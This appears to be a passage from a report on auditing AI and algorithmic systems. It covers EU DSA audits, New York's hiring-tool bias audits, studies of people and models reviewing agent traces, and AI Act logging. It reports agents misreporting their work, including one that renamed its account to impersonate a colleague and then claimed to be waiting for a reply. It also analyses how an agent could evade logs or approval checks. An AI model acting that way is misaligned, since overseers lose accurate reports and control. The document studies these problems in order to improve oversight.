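| 34(2): consider how recommender systems, advertising and so on affect them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
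| 34(3): keep the supporting documents | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| 35(1): reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were far more willing to confirm that a platform had kept its documents than that it had reduced its risks. Even a positive opinion on Article 35(1) may mean only that the platform linked each risk to a measure in its documents. Albert read all nineteen reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly made only procedural checks like this.

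The reports are more useful where the law sets a concrete task. Article 16(5) requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of auditors' opinions on this requirement were negative, up from 15%. A regulator could immediately question the platforms that received negative opinions. Because auditors must cover each obligation separately, outsiders can also compare platforms on a single obligation, as DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* does for the labelling of influencers' paid posts.

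Clearer criteria may make the vaguer obligations easier to audit. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children, under which asking users to state their own age is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, but Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* expected them to shape the third round of audits. In that round, Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. This gives a regulator both the company's reasons and the auditor's answer to them, which is much more useful than a finding that a policy exists.

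Auditors will soon have to apply the DSA to a chatbot. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. ChatGPT must meet the additional duties by the end of December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

### New York's impact ratio

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to tools that score or sort candidates for jobs and promotions in New York City. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

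The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool decides which applicants get an interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 250 | 70 | 28% | 0.93 |
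| Black | 200 | 48 | 24% | 0.80 |

The tool selected Black applicants at 80% of the rate for white applicants. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets no minimum ratio, and the official guidance published with it does not require employers to act on a bad result, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and still comply with the law.

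The ratio alone doesn't prove whether a tool is fair, since the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. A high ratio also doesn't prove that the tool is any good at choosing employees, since a tool that picked applicants at random would get ratios close to 1.00 if enough people applied.

### What the ratio leaves out

Many applicants do not state their race. Suppose another 400 people applied to the same employer without doing so, and the tool selected 100 of them. The calculation omits all 400. If half were white and half were Black, the published ratio of 0.80 would be consistent with either of these outcomes:

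| Selected among the 400 | White rate, everyone included | Black rate, everyone included | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 white, 20 Black | 200 of 600, or 33% | 68 of 400, or 17% | 0.51 |
| 20 white, 80 Black | 140 of 600, or 23% | 128 of 400, or 32% | 0.73 |

In the first case, the tool's results are much worse for Black applicants than the summary suggests, while in the second, white applicants do worse. Both cases are deliberately lopsided. The actual results probably fall somewhere between them, but the ratio alone is not enough to determine where.

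The city's rules also let auditors use data from other employers in some circumstances, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. This helps when an employer has little data of its own, but pooling can hide a problem. Suppose a large company and a small one use the same tool:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
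| Large company | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Small company | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.25 |
| Both together | 340 of 1,100 | 310 of 1,100 | 0.91 |

At the small company, the tool selected white applicants four times as often, even though the pooled ratio of 0.91 looks reassuring. A regulator who sees only the pooled ratio in the bottom row has no reason to visit that company.

Some tools score each applicant and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show that this measure can miss bias elsewhere in the range. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, but men have all of the top 20 scores. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, but an employer who interviews only the top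 20 will interview no women.

The audit company Eticas ran into related difficulties when it built software to automate these audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data reliability and the range of demographic groups among the issues that need attention. For instance, the required categories do not include age or disability, so a tool could reject every applicant over fifty without affecting any ratio for sex or race.

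Even so, unlike most of the DSA's reports, the ratio measures what the tool did to people, and anyone with the counts can recalculate it. An EU regulator can read hundreds of pages about YouTube's procedures without finding a comparable measurement of its recommender system. New York's summaries would be far more informative, and not much harder to read, if they also gave the selection rate for people of unknown race, each employer's own figures, and the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses.

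### Employers that publish nothing

A regulator can read only the summaries that employers publish, and early searches found very few. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found five companies' results soon after the law took effect. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18.

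The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover an employer only if it relies entirely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors can decide that the law does not apply, and it need not publish that decision. When an employer has posted nothing, an outsider therefore cannot tell whether it has broken the law or falls outside it, which is the problem the title *Null Compliance* refers to. Requiring employers to publish a one-line statement that they use no covered tool would at least give the regulator a claim to check.

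### One problem or seventeen

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that its enforcement was ineffective.

The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

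The gap does not mean that 17 companies broke the law. One company could account for several of the problems, and they remain only potential violations because the department declined to investigate them all fully. But both bodies examined the same companies' audits, so a difference this large suggests that the result depended heavily on how each body read them. Reviewers need a list of things to check, even when the record is very short. DLA Piper reports that the department had a formal workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and did not consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

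The 32 companies were also unusual, since all of them had published something. The department relied mainly on complaints to find the rest, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Rejected applicants also can't easily know that a tool was responsible, or that the employer should have published an audit of it.

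The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, closer reviews of bias audits and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. That refusal weakens its point about non-compliance, because the department will see little evidence of violations if it does not look for them.

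The department may be changing its approach. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and that automated decision-making is among its early priorities. The law firm advises companies to draw up a list of the hiring tools they use before the department asks for one.

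## Agent traces: what people miss when they review them

An AI agent's trace records far more than a hiring tool's impact ratio, but it is harder to read, and reviewers miss many of the agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of this problem, each with twelve participants who worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser. Its trace contains the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

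### The aquarium passes

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people do when they leave an agent working and come back later. One task was to calculate how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the participants in those attempts noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

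Suppose an adult day ticket costs $40, a youth ticket costs $28, the two-year-old gets in free, and passes for the family cost $300. The agent guesses that the youth ticket costs $20 and finds every other price.

| What the agent assumes | One visit | Four visits | Saving with passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct youth price of $28 | $108 | $432 | $132 |
| Guessed youth price of $20 | $100 | $400 | $100 |
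| Correct prices, with $5 off each paid ticket for local residents | $93 | $372 | $72 |

The steps are the same in every row and the sums are right, so a reviewer who checks the steps and the arithmetic could approve any of these answers. The resident discount isn't exactly an error either, because the user never said where the family lives. In the study, the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and only two participants noticed.

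The other tasks went better, though one of nine attempts to order a pizza and five of ten attempts to collect recipes went wrong. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

Participants could change the agent's plan and take over the browser, so these figures measure how well people and the agent did together. The next two studies tested reviewing alone by giving participants finished work.

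### Three ways to summarise a trace

In the second study, participants used one of three summaries to judge whether an answer was correct, and they could also consult the full trace. The first summary was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second was a short text that described the answer and the process, with links to screenshots. The third was a specification that listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. In the aquarium example, the agent might assume that the family does not live in Washington.

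| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The list of requirements did best but took longest. The gap between 39% and 65% is uncertain because the counts are small, at 9 and 15 wrong answers caught out of 23. Each summary also came with its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.

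### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Others were reassured because the display contained evidence for each criterion they could think of.

A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct result because agents usually follow a reasonable process even when they fail. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers (665) and 85% of the wrong ones (255). A reviewer who treats a reasonable process as proof will accept those 255 wrong answers. Seeing a reasonable process should raise the reviewer's confidence in an answer only from 70% to about 72%.

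An unreasonable process is much better evidence, because it seldom leads to a right answer. One participant correctly rejected a list of hikes recommended by people with children after noticing that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. Reviewing the process can catch a missing step like this, but it is much less likely to catch a step that the agent carried out badly, and a high-level flowchart hides the details of how each step was done. But participants struggled when the summary showed too little of the process. They went back to the full trace eight times when using the list of requirements and four times when using the flowchart.

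Some errors do not appear in the trace. Participants in the second and third studies saw ten different wrong answers, five of which left out something that belonged. In one, the agent reported that no gym within 200 metres of a New York park offered classes before 7 a.m., but three did. A reviewer can check every gym in the trace without learning about the ones the agent never considered. To find those, the reviewer has to start from a map, just as an auditor looking for missing payments has to start from the bank's statements.

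### A new display and the same missed errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the requirements and assumptions to the trace, so that clicking one took the reviewer to the relevant step or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
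| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they caught an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy comes to two verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that both extra correct verdicts came from accepting right answers. The new display therefore did not help participants catch more errors, but it did make them more confident about the errors they missed. The finding about confidence rests on 11 missed errors per display, and its margin of error only just excludes no effect. The evidence that the display saved time is weaker, since its margin of error includes no effect.

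The researchers suspect that check marks contributed to the false confidence. The new display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, whether or not it had met it. An auditor would treat the agent's report as a claim to test. A safer display would use check marks only for requirements that something other than the agent had confirmed, and label the rest "reported by the agent".

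Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Doing so may have reduced the difference between the displays, and several participants said they would not make that much effort in everyday use.

### Developers who supervise coding agents

People who supervise agents for a living often don't read the trace. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked. Afterwards they relied on several shortcuts:

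- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know well.

Some developers were much stricter when the code would become part of a larger system, and one read and approved every line. The shortcuts were also less risky than they sound, because the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. But 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same company, and agents now take on longer tasks than they did in mid-2025.

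Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what happens when code passes its tests but is wrong. They analysed results from 36 people aged 19 to 35 with at least basic Python skills. Each person completed six programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the tests in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning it passed the tests but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

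Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so confidence was almost useless as a warning. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better indicator, averaging 4.1 when they resolved the defect and 3.5 when they didn't.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that logs clicks and keystrokes as evidence of careful review would not record any such reading or thinking.

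A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Success also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Seeing their results between rounds may have helped participants, but they had also had more practice.

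This experiment was about reviewing code, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to review answers found on the web. In both studies, reviewers accepted work because they saw something associated with good work, either a sensible process or a passing test.

### When the reviewer is an AI model

Companies increasingly use AI models to check the work of other models, and the checking models can make the opposite mistake. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of several criteria, such as price and service, or failed exactly one. The checking model also received customer reviews, and if the recommendation was wrong, one of these reviews always revealed the error.

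The researchers then changed only the trace. Some versions had no trace, some had four short steps, and some had a longer check of each criterion. The most elaborate version added a statement that the agent had double-checked the criterion that a wrong recommendation violated. They analysed 4,551 verdicts in total.

The models caught 99% to 100% of errors, however elaborate the trace was. But they also wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations when there was no trace and 60% when the trace was most elaborate. Suppose a company uses a model to check 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The model catches nearly all 50 with or without the trace, but the most elaborate trace raises false alarms from about 370 to 570. A person may have to look into each one.

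One easily fixed cause was that the customer reviews in these versions did not identify the restaurant they described, a problem cited in about 60% of the mistaken rejections. Adding the restaurant's name cut false alarms sharply, from 96% to 65% for the worst model, Qwen3-Next-80B, with the most elaborate trace. Even with the names, three of the models raised more false alarms as the trace grew, apparently because they required proof of every claim in it. The rates for the other two models, both from Anthropic, changed little.

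AI models may still be misled by a plausible trace. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the evidence of an error was always in front of the models and concerned a single criterion, whereas the human reviewers often had to search for it. Chen and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, or models on hidden errors, and newer models may behave differently. Their result suggests that a company should test a model reader on correct work as well as faulty work, because a model that rejects everything would catch every error.

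### Would auditors do better?

None of these user studies included auditors, who may do better than the participants in some respects and worse in others. Auditors start from a claim and look for outside evidence, which makes them less likely to accept an explanation just because it is plausible. They also have more than five minutes to review a trace. But they usually know less about software. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. The experiments on the dilution effect suggest that long traces may also weaken the influence of relevant facts on an auditor's judgement.

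Many audit questions don't require anyone to judge the agent's work. An auditor can establish whether a person approved a payment without knowing whether the invoice was genuine. The studies matter more when the auditor asks what that approval was worth. The employee who clicks "approve" after glancing at an agent's summary is in much the same position as the participants. If such an employee misses 61% of the agent's errors, as participants did with silent defects, then 100 errors will leave 61 bad payments in the log, each with a real approval by a real person. To measure this at a particular company, an auditor could slip known errors into the queue and count how many the approvers stop. (Spotting that somebody has altered a trace afterwards is a different task.)

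### One record, several views

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) propose giving different readers different views of the same record. Each view would contain what its reader needs, and each action would have the same identifier in every view, so anyone with access could trace an entry back to the source.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Separate views of this run might contain the following.

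| Reader | Contents of the view |
|---|---|
| User who assigned the task | The agent copied no code, renamed an account and did not change it back |
| Developer | All 201 events, with the inputs and results of each tool call |
| Auditor | The renaming, the permission that allowed it, any approval, and the matching entry in the chat system's own log |
| Colleague who got the message | An AI agent sent it, who is responsible for the agent, and how to get a mistake corrected |

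The colleague has no use for 201 events, and a full trace could expose private data to people who don't need to see it. Separate views would address both problems. But every view except the developer's is a summary, and Shi and DiFranzo themselves warn that a summary can hide the decisive action. If the company built the user's view from the agent's own reports, that view would probably read "waiting for Alex Turner to reply" and omit the renaming.

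Agents' own reports leave out most of what they did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agent's final message referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this is harmless, since nobody needs a list of every file the agent opened. More worryingly, the reports left out just as much when a session later needed human correction, so a reviewer couldn't treat missing detail as a sign of trouble. The further the agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. A developer could therefore find that the plan and the report agree when neither matches the log.

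A summary may omit the evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the trace contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. In one, an agent checking distances to gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An AI model made these judgements and no person checked a sample, so the percentages are provisional. Still, an agent that ignores a contradiction while working is unlikely to mention it in the summary.

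A safer design would use fixed software rules to select the entries for each view directly from the log. One rule might include every action that changed something outside the agent's own workspace, which would catch the renaming. The agent's explanation could appear beside the entries, labelled as its own. An auditor could then check each view for omissions against the full record, and check the full record against the chat system's own log.

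Shi and DiFranzo did not test their proposal on readers. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, and one person did the main coding. Thirty-seven clearly described traces or other monitoring, but only one clearly described a way for people to challenge what an agent had done. An experiment could give some auditors the full trace and others a view designed for auditors, include runs in which that view omits the decisive action, and measure how often each group reaches a justified conclusion.

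## The EU AI Act's logging duty and a worked claim about an email agent

The European Union's AI Act will require many AI systems to record events automatically, so authorities will be able to request far more logs than they can now. The Act gives little detail about what the logs should contain and does not specify which log would settle a given claim. To settle claims, Zhao, whose invented email agent produced the entries tx-19 and tx-23, proposes that the firm and its auditor agree on the claim, the records and the rule for judging them before anyone opens a log.

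### What the Act requires

The logging duty covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or identifying people remotely by their faces. Others are part of a product, such as a medical device, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. An agent that summarises documents and emails them out would probably not be high-risk, but the same software would be if a company used it to rank job applications.

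Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text as the EU amended it in July 2026. For someone who wants to read the records, these provisions matter most:

| Article | Who has the duty or power | Content, simplified |
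|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 13 | Provider | The instructions describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 14 | Provider | People can oversee the system effectively, override it and stop it |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation for ten years |
| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |
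| 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to the logs it controls, if they give reasons for asking |
| 74 | National authorities | Full access to documentation and training data where necessary; source code only as a last resort |

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online text, gives three purposes for the logs: helping people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For each use, these logs must record the start and end times, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

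The Act has no such list for hiring tools. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide to this part of the Act, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A provider might therefore log every ranking the tool produced without logging whether a recruiter opened the application or changed the order. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that such logs are insufficient under Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what or from oversight that nobody exercised, and that a log of inputs, outputs and errors misses them. This is a demanding reading of a short article, and even a log that satisfied it would usually come from the provider's own software, so an outsider would still need something to check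 it against.

The six-month minimum for logs is short for an annual audit. Suppose an auditor arrives on 1 February 2029 to check a claim about all of 2028, and the company has kept its logs for exactly six months. The logs for January to July are gone. The auditor can still read how the provider designed the tool, because the provider must keep the documentation for ten years, but can't read what the tool did in those months. The Act also requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which may be longer than six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, may also change the period.

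The retention duty also covers only the logs that the high-risk system generates. A mail gateway or payment system that an agent cannot alter is arguably a separate system. The Act may therefore require a company to keep the agent's own log but allow it to delete the gateway or payment records that could show whether that log is complete.

Under *Article 21*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, a provider has to share logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a customer runs the tool on its own servers, the provider may have no logs to share. The authority would then have to ask the customer for them, and the customer has a general duty to cooperate. The provider's documentation must be in a language the authority can easily understand, but the article has no similar requirement for the logs.

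*Article 74*, in the European Commission's text, allows national authorities to see source code only if they need it to assess the system and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. The Commission's AI Office has additional powers to order a company to explain an AI system that belongs to a very large online platform or search engine, and to retain any data and documents the office considers necessary, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. An order to retain a gateway's log would close the gap in the retention duty if it came before the company deleted the log.

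Human oversight is harder to document. Article 14, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in a statute. An authority can easily check whether the system displayed a warning about the bias, but it cannot tell from an approval log whether the employee heeded the warning.

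### Later dates and unfinished standards

Companies do not yet have to comply with the duties on high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards, delays in setting up national authorities, and the risk of much higher costs. Article 74 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until the later dates, so the authorities probably have little to inspect under it.

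Many systems will remain exempt after those dates. A vendor that has lawfully sold a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A new paragraph, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lets the Commission limit the logging and oversight duties for products under Annex I where other EU law protects people at least as well.

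Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has recognised for a requirement, authorities presume that it meets the requirement. Two standards on logging are close to completion:

- ISO/IEC 24970 is the international one. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* summarises its scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems.
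- prEN 18229-1 is its European counterpart. The British standards body published a draft for comment in May, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Leon Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one its enquiry stage. Zhao reported that by late September the international text was still a final draft and the European text was awaiting approval. A shared information model could make logs from different vendors much easier to compare, but an auditor who wants to know whether a person approved every email would still have to decide which log to believe.

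### Rewriting the claim

The firm in Zhao's example states that "a person approves every external email" but does not specify a period, what counts as approval, or where an auditor should look. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things in advance, and rewrites the firm's statement to include them.

| Element | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: each external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. |
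| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | Agent log, written by the agent; grant log, written by the authorisation server; delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | The conditions for each of three verdicts |

A grant is a permission that the authorisation server issues. One grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count.

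The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one email within its scope broke P-7. It is supported if every email within its scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. In accounting terms, this is close to the auditor declining to give a conclusion.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. If the agent pasted a confidential document into the body of an email instead of attaching it, P-7 would not apply and the rewritten claim could still be true. The auditor's report has to state the rewritten claim, because a reader who saw only "supported" beside the firm's original sentence would believe more than the auditor had checked.

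### Five states of the evidence

Zhao follows the March claim through five situations, labelled A to E, in which the auditor has different records.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding on the email | Effect on the March claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings | None | Undecidable |
| B | Three logs that agree about tx-19 | Complied with P-7 | Undecidable until the auditor checks the rest |
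| C | Delivery and a logged click for tx-23, but no grant | Broke P-7 | Contradicted |
| D | An incomplete entry for tx-31, and an hour missing from the grant log | Undecidable | No support, but no contradiction |
| E | A valid signed log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email | No support, but no contradiction |

The settings in state A include an approval step. They also let the agent write to any address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. An auditor could criticise that permission straight away, but could not tell from the settings what the agent sent in March.

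For tx-19, the authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that Alvarez had approved a grant. Four seconds later, the gateway delivered the email to the recipient named in the grant, and the attachment hash it calculated also matched the grant. Three separately written records agree, so the auditor can conclude that this email complied.

The gateway also delivered tx-23, but the server's log contains no grant for it. If that log is complete for the period when someone could have issued one, this email alone contradicts the claim. If the log has a gap in that period, a grant may have existed, and the auditor cannot conclude that the claim is false.

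The firm lost an hour of the grant log when it moved its storage, and the agent's entry for tx-31 includes neither a grant nor the identifier that would link it to the other logs. Reporting a breach of P-7 would be a mistake, because Alvarez may well have approved the email during the missing hour.

This rule gives a firm an incentive to lose unfavourable logs, since a finding of "undecidable" looks better than "contradicted". Zhao recommends that the auditor report the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping. Such a failure is serious, especially if gaps keep appearing around the emails in question.

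In state E, the signature and hash chain on the agent's log are valid, but the gateway shows an email that the log omits. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same email account. If the gateway had recorded which program connected to it, the auditor could have ruled out some of these explanations.

### Why a signed log cannot show that nothing is missing

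Zhao proves that state E is not just a matter of poor software. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month.

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Emails with a grant | a, b | a, b |
| Emails in the agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| Emails in the gateway's log | a, b | a, b, c |
| Does the claim hold? | Yes | No |

The agent's log is identical in both histories, so any rule that an auditor applies to the log alone must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must give "undecidable".

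Signing the log does not help, because the agent signs the same two entries in both histories and both signatures are valid. The same is true of a hash chain. In the toy chain of payments, a log containing $120 and $450 ends with the hash 10 whether or not a third payment went out without an entry. Even a checkpoint saved with an outside party would not reveal a payment that nobody had logged. (An experiment with altered agent records has measured this weakness in practice.)

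An auditor can tell the two histories apart from the gateway's log, because email c appears only in the second. The same reasoning applies beyond email. If an agent could have broken a rule without changing any of the independent records an auditor reads, those records cannot support a claim that it never did.

Approval records can have a similar problem. If only the agent's interface recorded that Alvarez approved an email, that record could be the same whether Alvarez approved it or nobody did, so it cannot support the claim that a person approved every email.

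An auditor can refute the claim without knowing about every email. Once the records establish that the agent sent tx-23 and that no grant covered it, the claim is false, whatever else happened in March. Supporting the claim requires evidence about any emails the auditor has not seen, or evidence that there were none. Refutation can still be difficult, because the violation in tx-23 is a missing grant and the auditor needs a complete grant log to establish it.

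An auditor should still report how many emails broke the rule. If the gateway delivered 2,000 emails with attachments in March and one lacked a grant, that email contradicts the claim, which covered every email, even though 99.95% complied. Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality, which financial auditors use to decide how much a single exception matters. A firm that cannot truthfully claim that every email complied could claim that at least 95% did, and an auditor could test that with 59 emails drawn at random from the gateway's log.

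### The assumptions behind the proof

The argument depends on a simple model of who can do what. Some of its assumptions are stronger than they look.

**The audited party may omit actions but never invents them.** This assumption matters for tx-23 because people and the agent may share an email account, so the evidence that the agent sent the email is its own log entry. It is usually reasonable to trust an entry that counts against its writer, but much less reasonable to assume that an agent's log never contains a false entry that makes the agent look good.

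**Independent writers record accurately, and the audited party cannot alter their records.** Zhao treats the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, while other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorisation server. That suits an internal audit. An outside auditor or regulator has to treat the whole firm as the audited party, and the firm controls all three logs. The outsider would also need either to test who can change the gateway's log or to get a delivery record from another company.

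**An approval under a signed-in account came from the account's holder.** This assumption fails if colleagues share a password. It could also fail if the agent operates a browser in which Alvarez is already signed in, because the agent itself might then click "approve" on the authorisation server.

A complete log contains every event of the kind it records. Somebody has to check that a log is complete, perhaps by confirming that its entries are numbered consecutively and that the server was running all month.

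Even if all of these assumptions hold, the gateway log supports the claim only if no email can bypass the gateway. P-7 covers only email, so an agent that could also upload files to a website could send out the firm's documents without approval and without breaking the policy.

The proof also requires a rule that is never wrong, whereas an auditor giving reasonable assurance accepts a small risk of error. If outside testers had repeatedly tried and failed to make the agent send unlogged emails, an auditor could sensibly place more trust in its log. That added trust would come from the tests, and a signature would not increase it.

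### A click, a grant and a person's understanding

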